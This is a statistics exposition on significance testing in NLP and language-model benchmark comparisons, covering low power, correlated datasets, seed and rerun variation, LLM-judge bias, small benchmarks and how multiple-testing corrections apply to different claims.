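A test's power can easily be as low as 0.3. Suppose that two models answer the same 1,000 questions and that, on 10% of them, exactly one model is right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about one percentage point. If A's true lead is one point, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level has a power of 26%.

Card and colleagues made the first broad estimate for NLP in 2020. They collected claimed improvements on GLUE, a set of English-language benchmarks, and on SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark for answering questions about a text. They then estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that a test would detect with 80% power. Some of their results, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

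| Benchmark | Test items | Smallest improvement with 80% power | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Most of the papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues predicted the power of each comparison from the others. By this estimate, only 46% of the comparisons had at least 80% power. They also estimated that a typical machine translation test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point.

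Power varies so much between benchmarks that a count across them is hard to interpret. A model with a true lead of one point on all five benchmarks in the table would very probably get a star on QNLI and QQP but probably not on WNLI. A reader might conclude that the model is good at some tasks and not at others, when the stars mostly reflect the number of test items.

Many language model benchmarks are still small. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that leading tests of AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 questions, and one well-known test has fewer than 100. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result if the researcher ignores that both answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points. If the researcher also averages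 over many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough.

Averaging helps because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at the median level of variation, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures cover only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. As Wang points out, repeated runs cannot remove the uncertainty from having sampled those tasks rather than others.

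Power is lowest when the two models are nearly the same, as when researchers compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely and compare it with the original. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for the difference that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level will detect with at least 80% power:

difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d / n)

If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the items, the smallest detectable difference is 8.9 points with 100 items and 4.0 points with 500. Zhuang and colleagues compared four models with their compressed versions on four benchmarks, using 500 items from each. The largest of the 16 differences was 3.2 points, below the 4.0-point threshold. But they assumed the 10% rather than measuring it. At 5%, the threshold would be 2.8 points, and the largest difference would exceed it.

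A missing significance star in such a comparison is very weak evidence that the models are equal. Singh (2026) argues in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that anyone claiming equality should state a margin in advance and test whether the difference lies within it. For a margin of two points, the typical comparison needs about 2,164 items on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 749 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The version of GPQA that Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* has only 448 questions, so even the whole benchmark is too small for the typical comparison.

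Yauney and colleagues studied the opposite practice of shrinking benchmarks to save money. They reduced MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to 25 questions and compared models of about the same size. For 51% of the pairs, the two models were too close for the short version to reliably rank them in the same order as the full one.

Some researchers have responded to low power by pooling their data instead of counting separate results. *JudgeSense* (2026) examines how much language models that grade other models' answers change their verdicts when the prompt changes. On three of its four tasks, roughly half of the separate results were smaller than the effect that their own sample could reliably detect, so the paper bases its main claims on pooled data. Comparing the detectable effect with the observed effect is a rough check, because the observed effect is itself noisy. Card and colleagues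 advise against judging the power of a finished experiment by its own result, and recommend calculating it beforehand for a range of plausible differences.

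## Datasets that overlap or resemble one another

The formula 1 − (1 − α)^N holds only for independent tests, but NLP datasets often share sentences, sources or translations, and researchers usually run the same two trained models on all of them. This dependence changes the chance of at least one false win and how many tend to occur together, but not their average number.

### What holds under any dependence

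Suppose that A and B are exactly equally good on all N datasets and that each test produces a false win with probability exactly α. For dataset i, let Iᵢ be 1 if the test gives a false win and 0 otherwise. The number of false wins is then V = I₁ + … + I_N. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even if the terms depend on one another, and the average of each Iᵢ is just the probability of a false win on that dataset:

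E[V] = E[I₁] + … + E[I_N] = α + … + α = N × α

If A and B are equally good and each test has a 5% chance of a false win for A, 12 datasets produce 0.6 false wins on average, even if all 12 are copies of one another. With copies, A wins falsely on all 12 with probability 5% and on none with probability 95%, so the average is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. The average is lower if B is better on some datasets or if a test errs less than 5% of the time.

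The average also puts a ceiling on the family-wise error rate. Take a quantity that is 1 if there is at least one false win and 0 if there is none. It can never be larger than V, because V is a whole number and is at least 1 whenever a false win occurs. Its average, which is the family-wise error rate, therefore can't be larger than the average of V:

P(V ≥ 1) ≤ E[V] = N × α

The rate can't be below α either, since that is the chance of a false win on any one dataset. With α at 5% and 12 datasets, the rate must lie between 5% and 60%. It is 46% if the datasets are independent, and reaches 60% only if false wins never occur together. With 20 or more datasets, the upper bound is at least 100%, so it doesn't constrain the rate.

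The average is also the product of two numbers, the chance of at least one false win and the average number of false wins in tables that have any:

N × α = P(V ≥ 1) × E[V given V ≥ 1]

Positive correlation between the tests makes false wins tend to come in groups. Because the left side is fixed, those groups must be rarer.

### Thirty-three tests with shared luck

Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, study a simple model in which every pair of tests has the same correlation ρ. The test statistic for dataset i is

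Xᵢ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

Here U is luck that all the datasets share and Zᵢ is luck on dataset i alone. All of these are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. In a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, A wins on dataset i if Xᵢ is above 1.645. Once U is fixed, the tests are independent again, so the chance of no false win in 33 tests is a 33rd power. Averaging over U gives

family-wise error rate = 1 − E[Φ((1.645 − √ρ × U) / √(1 − ρ))³³]

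where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. For 33 datasets on which A and B are equally good, the results are:

| Correlation | At least one false win | Average number | Average number if there is at least one | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.65 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1.65 | 2.6 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.65 | 4.0 | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 1.65 | 33 | 5% |

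At a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false win is half what it is under independence, but the chance of five or more is five times as high. Both differences come from the shared luck, U. When U is 0, each test has a 1% chance of a false win. That chance rises to 9% when U is 1 and to 37% when U is 2. At 37%, one table would contain about a dozen false wins.

Judging a count of wins as if the datasets were independent can therefore mislead a reader. With 33 tests, luck alone produces nine or more wins in about one table in 40,000 if the tests are independent, but in about one in 20 if their correlation is 0.5. The "smallest surprising counts" for independent datasets are too low for datasets with correlated results.

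Owen (2005) makes the same point in *Variance of the number of false discoveries* about genetic studies with very many tests: the expected number of false discoveries is easy to obtain, but dependence between the tests greatly affects the variance of the number. In the 33-test example, the standard deviation of the number of false wins rises from 1.3 under independence to 3.4 at a correlation of 0.5.

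Real data can behave this way too. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* examined measurements of DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that tend to vary together. No true differences existed, and the researchers applied a standard correction for multiple testing. More than 95% of the analyses gave no false findings, as the correction is designed to ensure. In some of the rest, up to 20% of all features were false findings. Someone who saw only one such analysis would find its long list of findings convincing.

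### How NLP datasets come to share luck

The most obvious source of dependence is shared test items. If two datasets of equal size share a fraction f of their items, and each item contributes independently to the difference in accuracy, the correlation between the two measured differences is f. Two such datasets that share half their items therefore have a correlation of 0.5. If one dataset is contained in another and makes up a fraction f of it, the correlation is √f, or 0.71 if it makes up half.

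Two of the comparisons that Dror and colleagues reanalysed have overlaps of this kind. One is on sentiment classification, where a program decides whether a product review is positive or negative. Each program was trained on reviews of one type of product and tested on reviews of another. The four types (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances) give 12 combinations but only four test sets, of 2,000 reviews each, so every combination shares its test set with two others. If the book reviews happen to suit A, three p-values are likely to fall together. They won't be perfectly correlated, because the programs in those three combinations were trained on different reviews and won't give identical answers.

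The other comparison, on word similarity, uses 12 datasets. One of them, WS-353, is the union of two others, WS-353-SIM and WS-353-REL. Any word pair that favours A in one of the smaller sets also favours A in WS-353. The √f rule is only a rough guide here because the score is a rank correlation rather than an average over items.

Reusing a dataset for several tasks has a similar effect. In the comparison of African-language models, three of the 12 tasks came from SIB-200. The three tasks used the same or similar texts, and only the categories or the type of task changed.

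Translated benchmarks share content even though their text differs. A researcher may test models A and B on one exam in ten languages. If a question suits A in English, it probably suits A in Swahili too, because the facts and reasoning are the same. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* lists translated items, along with questions about the same reading passage, among the groups that researchers should treat as correlated. Ten translations of 500 questions contain less information than 5,000 unrelated questions, although they show more about how the models handle each language.

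Chance can skew results in the same direction even on unrelated datasets if a researcher trains each algorithm once and tests that one copy on all of them. Training involves random elements, such as the starting values and the order of the examples, so a lucky run could help A on many datasets at once. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeated the training of a language model and changed only the random element. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. Because the experiment used a fixed benchmark, it doesn't show how much of a lucky run's advantage carries over from one dataset to another.

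### Simulations with correlated tests

Dror and colleagues followed their simulation of 100 independent datasets with one in which some of the datasets were dependent. Algorithm A was again no better than B on any dataset. Of the 100 test statistics, 34 were independent, 33 had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, and 33 had a correlation of 0.5. Counting the datasets on which A won significantly gave too high a total in 94.3% of 1,000 runs.

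That is lower than the exact value of 0.994 for independent tests. The size of the drop depends on whether the two correlated groups share the same U. In the model above, the chance of at least one false win is 0.944 if they do and 0.962 if each group has its own. The reported figure fits a shared U. Either way, the plain count is nearly always wrong, because the 34 independent tests alone have an 83% chance of producing a false win.

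Dependence had a larger effect on the corrected count based on Fisher's method, which assumes independence. That count was too high with probability 0.234, against an intended limit of 0.05. The count based on Bonferroni's method, which doesn't assume independence, was too high with probability 0.046. Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, lists Fisher's method among methods valid for independent p-values and Bonferroni's among the more conservative methods for general dependence.

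Fisher's method multiplies the p-values together and checks whether the product is unusually small. If a researcher accidentally lists one dataset twice, with a p-value of 0.06 each time, Fisher's method counts the copy as new evidence and gives a combined p-value of 0.024. If A and B were equally good, a researcher who made this mistake would wrongly find a difference 9.3% of the time instead of 5%. Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.12, so the copy makes a false claim less likely.

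Bonferroni's method is often much stricter than necessary when tests are correlated. Das and Bhandari simulated it with 10,000 tests at a correlation of 0.5 and found a family-wise error rate of 1.2%, against a target of 5%.

Dependence also undermines the sign test when each dataset serves as one observation. With 20 independent datasets and two equally good algorithms, A leads on 15 or more only 2.1% of the time. If the measured differences have a correlation of 0.5, as in the model above, A is equally likely to lead on any number of datasets from 0 to 20, so it leads on 15 or more with probability 6/21, or 29%. Correlation therefore makes a false overall result from the sign test far more likely, even though it makes a false win in the per-dataset tests less likely. A researcher who switches to the sign test to avoid counting significance stars should first check that the datasets are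 reasonably separate.

Comparisons of several models on one set of questions are dependent for a different reason. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* reports a simulation of four equally good language models that answer the same 400 questions, which gives six pairs to test. If the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The rate observed in 2,000 repetitions was 19.2%, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

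The shortfall arises because each model belongs to three pairs. If one model happens to get favorable questions, it tends to beat all three of the others, so the false differences occur together. A direct calculation for four equally good models and a large number of questions gives 20%, in line with the simulation. The formula that assumes independence somewhat overestimates the rate, but the true rate is still about four times the 5% false-positive rate of each individual test.

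### How many separate pieces of evidence a set of benchmarks gives

Several recent papers measure how strongly language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) calculated the "effective dimensionality" of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models on six benchmarks. This number would be 6 if the six scores varied equally and were uncorrelated, and 1 if they all rose and fell together. It was 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96. The 14 subjects within MMLU-Pro, from biology to economics, had an effective dimensionality of only 1.1.

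Results are similar for other collections of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for five benchmarks, but from only 19 models. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between MMLU-Pro and the programming benchmark HumanEval, so not every pair of benchmarks is redundant.

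*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 benchmarks, many of them for AI agents. Its researchers picked benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the one least correlated with those already picked. After 12 picks, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, with one of the 12. The cutoff is a matter of judgement, because a correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half the variation in one benchmark's scores unexplained by the other.

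Putting these effective numbers into the formula for false wins would be a mistake. Using 1.7 datasets instead of six would lower the chance of at least one false win from 26% to 8%, but the effective numbers come from correlations between the scores of many different models. A large model usually beats a small one on both BBH and MMLU-Pro, so the scores correlate even if the benchmarks have no questions in common. The false-win formula depends on whether a chance selection of questions that favours A over B on one benchmark makes the same more likely on the other. If the questions are separate samples and the models are fixed, it doesn't, and the chance of at least one false win is still 26%.

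The effective number would be wrong even if the test errors did have these correlations. For 33 tests with a correlation of 0.5, the same measure of dimensionality gives 3.7, but the chance of a false win is 41%, about the same as for 10 independent tests.

Correlations between datasets affect how true wins should be interpreted. If A is really better than B on BBH, it is probably better on MMLU-Pro as well, so a second win there adds little evidence that A is good at many different things. A researcher who finds A better on all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro has good evidence for one broad advantage but much weaker evidence for 14 separate ones.

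Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, show how repetition distorts an overall ranking. They took published scores for 354 versions of language models and listed some benchmarks several times. The copies contained no new data, yet they moved a model by an average of 1.95 places when every listing had equal weight, and by 0.63 places when similar benchmarks shared their weight. A count of significant wins also gives every listing equal weight, so each copy of a dataset on which A wins adds one to the count. Lin and Lin point out, however, that a related benchmark can still supply a fresh measurement. A second benchmark with new questions about the same skill helps check whether A's lead on the first was luck.

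These correlations may also be weaker among the models that researchers compare, which are often close in size and ability. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selection of 188 better-known models. The effective dimensionality of the six benchmarks was 1.4 among moderately strong models and 2.5 among the strongest. A win on one benchmark is therefore a less reliable guide to the others when comparing two leading models than it is across the whole leaderboard.

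## When the single tests err more often than stated

The calculations so far assumed that each test has a 5% chance of a false win when A and B are equally good. The tests that NLP researchers run often have a higher chance, and even a small excess adds up over many datasets. With 12 independent datasets, a 5% chance on each gives a 46% chance of at least one false win. The chance of at least one false win rises to 63% if the true chance on each dataset is 8%, and to 72% if it is 10%.

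Correcting for the number of datasets does not remove this excess. With 12 datasets, for example, Bonferroni's method counts a p-value as significant only if it is at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. This limits false wins only if the p-values are accurate. When a test leaves out a source of chance variation, its p-values are too small, and too many of them fall below even the stricter threshold.

### One trained model in place of an algorithm

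Training a neural network involves chance, so the same algorithm produces a different model each time. The usual tests treat the two trained models as fixed and account only for chance in which text ended up in the dataset. They can correctly show that one model trained with A is better than one trained with B, even if the algorithms are equally good on average over many training runs.

To measure how often this happens, Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, compared an algorithm with itself. For each of seven word-labelling tasks, they trained the same network 100,000 times and changed nothing but the random numbers. They then split the models into two groups, paired them off and ran a bootstrap test at the 0.05 level on each pair. They expected at most 5% of the pairs to differ significantly, but the actual shares were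 much higher:

| Task | One training run each | Best of 50 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Entities (ACE 2005) | 29% | 25% |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34% | 29% |
| Phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 18% | 16% |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 31% | 22% |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 33% | 26% |
| German names (GermEval 2014) | 27% | 17% |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 11% | 9% |

For the right-hand column, they kept the model that scored best on separate development data, as many researchers do. This helped only a little, because a model's development score barely predicted its test score.

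If the seven tasks are independent, someone who runs this comparison once on each has an 89% chance of finding at least one significant difference, instead of the 30% expected from the stated error rate. About half of these differences favour the group labelled "new", so the chance of at least one false win for that group is about 63%.

The size of the effect depends on how much variation the test leaves out. Let s be the standard error that comes from sampling the test items, and let t be the standard deviation that training adds to the difference between A and B. The measured difference then varies with standard deviation √(s² + t²), but a one-sided test at the 0.05 level declares a win as soon as the lead exceeds 1.645 × s. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed,

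chance of a false win = 1 − Φ(1.645 / √(1 + (t/s)²)),

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. The last column of the next table uses the corrected threshold of 0.0042.

| Omitted variation relative to sampling error (t/s) | False win on one dataset | At least one in 12 datasets | At least one in 12, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 46% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 58% | 10% |
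| 1 | 12% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 23% | 96% | 78% |

The table assumes that the researcher trains both algorithms again for each dataset. If they instead train each algorithm once and use the same two models in all 12 tests, false wins tend to occur together.

The standard deviation between training runs can realistically be twice the standard error from the choice of test sentences. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) describes a model that searches for related sentences in ancient texts. The 95% interval for how often it ranked the right sentence first was 58% to 63%, accounting only for the choice of test sentences. That implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, while the standard deviation over three training runs was 2.9 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* also found a ratio of about 2. The search model's lead over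 the next best model was 13 points, far too large for either source of variation to explain. On a second task, its lead over another model exceeded the variation between training runs on only one of three measures.

Starting both algorithms from the same random seed (the number that determines all the random choices) does not solve the problem. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that the same seed can affect different methods very differently. The paper recommends training each method with several seeds, resampling the test items for each trained model, and pooling all the results into one interval.

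Researchers who measure training variation still have to choose a sensible threshold. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 54 tokenizers, programs that split text into the units a language model reads. The researchers retrained models for five of the tokenizers with new seeds and corrected their p-values for multiple tests. For averages over 31 languages, they required a difference of about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. For single languages, they called a difference "larger than seed variation" if it exceeded the standard deviation of one run. Two equally good tokenizers would differ by that much 48% of the time, or in about 15 of the 31 languages.

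None of this matters if the claim is only about two particular models. Someone who downloads a released model gets that exact copy, so that copy is the right one to test.

### Repeated answers to the same questions

Because a language model's answers vary between runs, researchers often run small benchmarks several times. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) mention a widely used index that ran a 30-question mathematics exam ten times. This gives 300 answers to only 30 different questions.

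A researcher who enters all 300 answers as separate test items will get p-values that are too small. Kübler and colleagues consider the extreme case in which every rerun gives the same answers. The reruns add no information, but they multiply the number of disputed items, so any lead, however small, becomes significant with enough reruns. In the earlier example, A won 30 of 50 disputed items, which gives a p-value of 0.101. If the researcher enters two identical runs, A wins 60 of 100 and the p-value is 0.028. With ten runs, A wins 300 of 500 and the p-value is about 1 in 200,000.

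When two runs give identical results, an algorithm no better than B appears significantly better up to 10% of the time, and with ten such runs, up to 34%. Over 12 such datasets, the chance of at least one false win is 72% with two runs and over 99% with ten. A stricter threshold doesn't prevent this, because enough reruns will push the p-value below any threshold. Real reruns differ somewhat, which makes the inflation smaller.

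Kübler and colleagues instead average each model's scores on each question, so that every question counts once. They then use a permutation test, which swaps the two models' averages on randomly chosen questions, repeats this thousands of times, and checks how often the resulting lead is at least as large as the real one. Salzberg warned of a similar mistake in 1997. Cross-validation splits a dataset into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. Salzberg noted that if researchers repeat this with new splits, it is invalid to treat the repetitions as independent trials, because they all use the same data.

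Different questions can also overlap in what they measure. If a model misreads a passage, it may get several questions about that passage wrong. With m questions per passage and a correlation of ρ between the differences on any two of them, the variance of the average difference is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the questions were independent. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.25, the variance doubles, and a test that treats the questions as independent has the 12% error rate in the third row of the table above.

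Some researchers make the opposite mistake and use the spread between reruns as their only error bar. This spread reflects only what Wang calls prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question. It leaves out data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. In one comparison of two versions of a model on 500 software-repair tasks, the standard error from data noise was only about a sixth of that from prediction noise. With a single run, ignoring data noise would hardly matter. But averaging over 36 runs cuts the standard error from prediction noise to a sixth of its single-run value, which makes the two about equal. A test based only on the spread between runs would then give a false win 12% of the time, and with 144 runs the rate would be 23%. Error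 bars based only on that spread therefore become less reliable as more runs are averaged, even though the comparison itself becomes more precise.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb for checking a published lead without each model's answers to the individual questions. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models on a question is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. For 500 questions and 50% accuracy, this gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so a lead has to be at least about 3.7 points to be significant in a one-sided test.

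### Benchmarks with few questions

Many tests rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that an average over many independent items is approximately normally distributed. With few items, the approximation can be poor, and the estimated standard error can be far too small. For example, if a model gets all 20 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks for which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, their nominal 95% intervals missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The intervals also missed too often in comparisons of two models on the same small set of questions. Bootstrap intervals did badly too, because a small dataset may lack much of the variety in the wider population, and resampling cannot supply it.

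Suppose A and B are compared on 20 questions. A alone is right on three, B alone is right on none, and they agree on the other 17. The normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.034, a significant win for A. The exact test treats the three questions where they differ as coin tosses and gives 1/8, or 0.125, which is not significant.

If two equally good models disagree on a fifth of such questions on average, the normal approximation produces a false win 6.2% of the time and the exact test only 0.9%. Over 12 datasets, the chance of at least one false win is 53% with the approximation and 10% with the exact test. However, the exact test has less power, since A can't win unless the models disagree on at least five questions.

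Correcting for 12 datasets doesn't make the approximation reliable. If A wins all six disputed questions, the approximate p-value is 0.002, which is below the corrected threshold of 0.0042, but the exact p-value is 0.016. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks and, for the accuracy of a single model, Wilson's older interval formula.

### A measure that favours one algorithm

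Researchers increasingly use a language model as a judge to score other models' answers. Such judges are systematically biased, for example toward longer answers. If A's answers are longer than B's but equally good, the judge will score A higher, and this bias will count as a real advantage in the test.

A bias toward A of one standard error gives A a false win 26% of the time. A larger dataset makes this worse because it shrinks the standard error but not the bias. With four times as many items, the rate is 64%.

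Close agreement with human scores, which researchers often cite to defend an LLM judge, does not rule out false positives. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight preference becomes statistically significant. Arawjo recommends having people score some of the items and using their scores to estimate and subtract the judge's bias.

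### One standard test set

NLP researchers usually train and test on a standard split of a dataset so that their results are comparable. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) checked whether published rankings depended on that split. They retrained six part-of-speech taggers published between 2000 and 2018 on Wall Street Journal articles. On the standard split, each tagger was significantly better than all those ranked below it.

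They then divided the sentences at random 20 times and repeated the tests with a correction for the 20 trials. Most of the differences between neighbours in the ranking held up, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS, another of the six, did not. Stanford had scored 97.35% to LAPOS's 97.22% on the standard division, but it was significantly better in only 1 of the 20 random divisions. On a newly annotated version of much of the same text, it was never significantly better, and it scored lower than LAPOS in 14 of 20.

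The correction made significance harder to reach, so the lack of significant wins is weak evidence by itself. The lower scores are stronger evidence. Gorman and Bedrick suspect that researchers unconsciously fit their methods to a test set they know well, and that papers that show no improvement on it are rarely published. An algorithm may then win on that test set but have no advantage on other text. The p-value does not reflect this, because the significance test assumes the dataset is a fresh random sample.

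Random divisions can put sentences from one article in both the training and the test data, which makes the test easier. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random divisions also make performance look too good. Even deliberately hard divisions, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, often underestimated the errors on new text.

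### Choices that count as extra tests

Even if every p-value is accurate, a researcher who runs several tests on a dataset and reports only the best one raises the chance of a false win. With three independent measures, the chance on one dataset is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. A researcher who picks the best of the three on each of 12 datasets has run 36 tests, and the chance of at least one false win is

1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84.

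A correction can fix this only if it covers all 36 tests. Correcting for just the 12 reported tests leaves a 14% chance of a false win. In practice, measures are usually correlated, so the true figures are somewhat lower.

*What's in a p-value in NLP?* (Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues, 2014) shows how much such choices can matter by comparing LAPOS with the Stanford tagger on ten datasets. The programs differed significantly on three datasets by the usual measure, the share of words labelled correctly, and the Stanford tagger was better on one of those. The paper reports significant differences on nine datasets when the measure can be freely chosen from three, though its printed p-values give eight. Some of these differences may be real, since a program can be better at unfamiliar words without being better overall.

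They also tried leaving out long sentences, as some parsing researchers did at the time. By choosing the maximum length freely, they could find a significant difference on eight of the ten datasets. To measure the effect when there was no real difference, they repeatedly drew two samples from the same distribution. A single test gave a significant result 4.8% of the time. When they could choose between two measures and between two random halves of the data, this rose to 16.2%.

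Choosing the size of the dataset after seeing results also raises the risk of a false positive. A researcher who runs a two-sided test after each quarter of the data, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 13% chance of one. Søgaard and colleagues found that on six of the ten datasets, a significant difference between the taggers disappeared as they added text. They took this as evidence that small samples produce more false positives, but a valid test at a size fixed in advance gives a false positive at most 5% of the time, however small the sample.

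Søgaard and colleagues proposed a stricter significance level of 0.0025 for all NLP research. They guessed that one new method is better than the best existing method for every ten that are not, and that tests detect half of the real improvements. Under these assumptions, only half of significant results are true at a level of 0.05, compared with about 95% at 0.0025. They called these inputs somewhat arbitrary and warned that a stricter level would not make up for biased data or poor measures.

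Tuning multiplies the tests in the same way. Researchers adjust an algorithm's settings until it performs well, and with language models they also rewrite the prompt. Salzberg argued that every adjustment is a separate experiment if the researcher judges it on the test data. If ten settings are no better than B and are tested independently, the chance of at least one false win on a dataset is 40%. Few researchers count their adjustments, and nobody can count the ones earlier researchers made to an existing algorithm on the same public data.

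Salzberg proposes setting aside part of the training data for tuning and using the test data only after fixing every setting. The researcher can then tune without limit and still get a valid p-value. In a 1996 survey that Salzberg cites, only 3 of 43 papers on neural networks in leading journals used separate data for tuning.

No single research group can fully correct for tests that other groups run. Salzberg imagined 100 groups independently comparing two equally good algorithms. About five would find a significant difference at the 0.05 level and publish it, while the others would move on. Even if each group uses several datasets and corrects for them, we can still expect up to five groups to get a false result. Rerunning a published comparison on the same benchmark will not expose the error, because the same programs on the same data give the same result. Salzberg concluded that a real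 replication needs new data.

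## Which claims need a correction

Suppose a results table has significance stars on 4 of its 20 datasets, with no correction for multiple testing. A researcher could conclude that A is better on at least one dataset, on at least four, or on those particular four. These claims have different null hypotheses and different chances of being false. Some other claims need no correction.

### Five claims from one table

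The next table lists five claims that a researcher might make about 20 independent datasets. The last column gives the worst-case chance of a false claim if the researcher tests every dataset at the 0.05 level.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Stars required | Chance of a false claim, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better on at least one dataset | A is better on none | Any one | 64% |
| A is better on at least four datasets | A is better on three or fewer | Any four | 58% |
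| A is better on each dataset with a star | For each dataset, A is no better on it | One on each dataset named | 64% |
| A is better on all 20 datasets | A is no better on at least one | All 20 | 5% |
| A is better on one dataset chosen in advance | A is no better on that dataset | One on that dataset | 5% |

The claim about at least one dataset has the global null as its null hypothesis. It is a weak claim even when true. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2016) gives an example with two cases of five studies each. In the first, the p-values are 10⁻²⁰⁰, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. In the second, they run from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶. The first case is more significant by Fisher's method, although only one of its studies shows any effect and a technical fault could explain that result.

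A researcher who wants to show that A's advantage is not confined to one dataset can fix a number u in advance and claim that A is better on at least u datasets. The partial conjunction null is the statement that A is better on fewer than u of the N datasets. With k as the true number of datasets on which A is better,

partial conjunction null: k < u

claim: k ≥ u

If u is 1, this is the global null, and if u is N, it is the null hypothesis for the claim about all datasets. Dror and colleagues recommend values in between, arguing that a claim about at least one dataset gives no evidence of consistency, while a claim about all of them is often too demanding.

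Without a correction, the researcher claims "at least u" after seeing u stars. The worst case is that A is better on exactly u − 1 datasets and certain to win on all of them. One false win among the other N − u + 1 datasets then completes the set, so

chance of a false claim = 1 − (1 − α)^(N − u + 1).

For 20 datasets, this is 64% when u is 1, 43% when u is 10, 10% when u is 19 and 5% when u is 20. Researchers usually count the stars first and then set u to that number. The corrected count, a lower bound on k, accounts for choosing u this way.

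A researcher who names the datasets on which A is better makes a separate claim about each. If any significance star is wrong, so is the claim about that dataset. The chance of at least one false claim is 64% if A is better on none of the datasets and 54%, as in the earlier example, if A is better on five.

A claim about a dataset chosen in advance needs no correction for the other tests. Someone who builds A for Swahili and names Swahili before running any test has a 5% chance of a false win there, whether they test one dataset or 20. That rate no longer holds if they switch to Hausa after the Swahili result is not significant.

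### Better on every dataset

The boldest claim in the table needs no correction. Berger (1980) proved the general result in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, using upholstery fabric as an example. A fabric is acceptable only if it is strong enough, colourfast and fire-resistant, so the buyer tests each property separately at level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

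Suppose the claim "A is better on all N datasets" is false. Then A is no better on at least one dataset, say the German one. The researcher makes the claim only if all N tests are significant, including the German one. The German test is significant with probability at most α, so the probability that all N tests are significant is also at most α.

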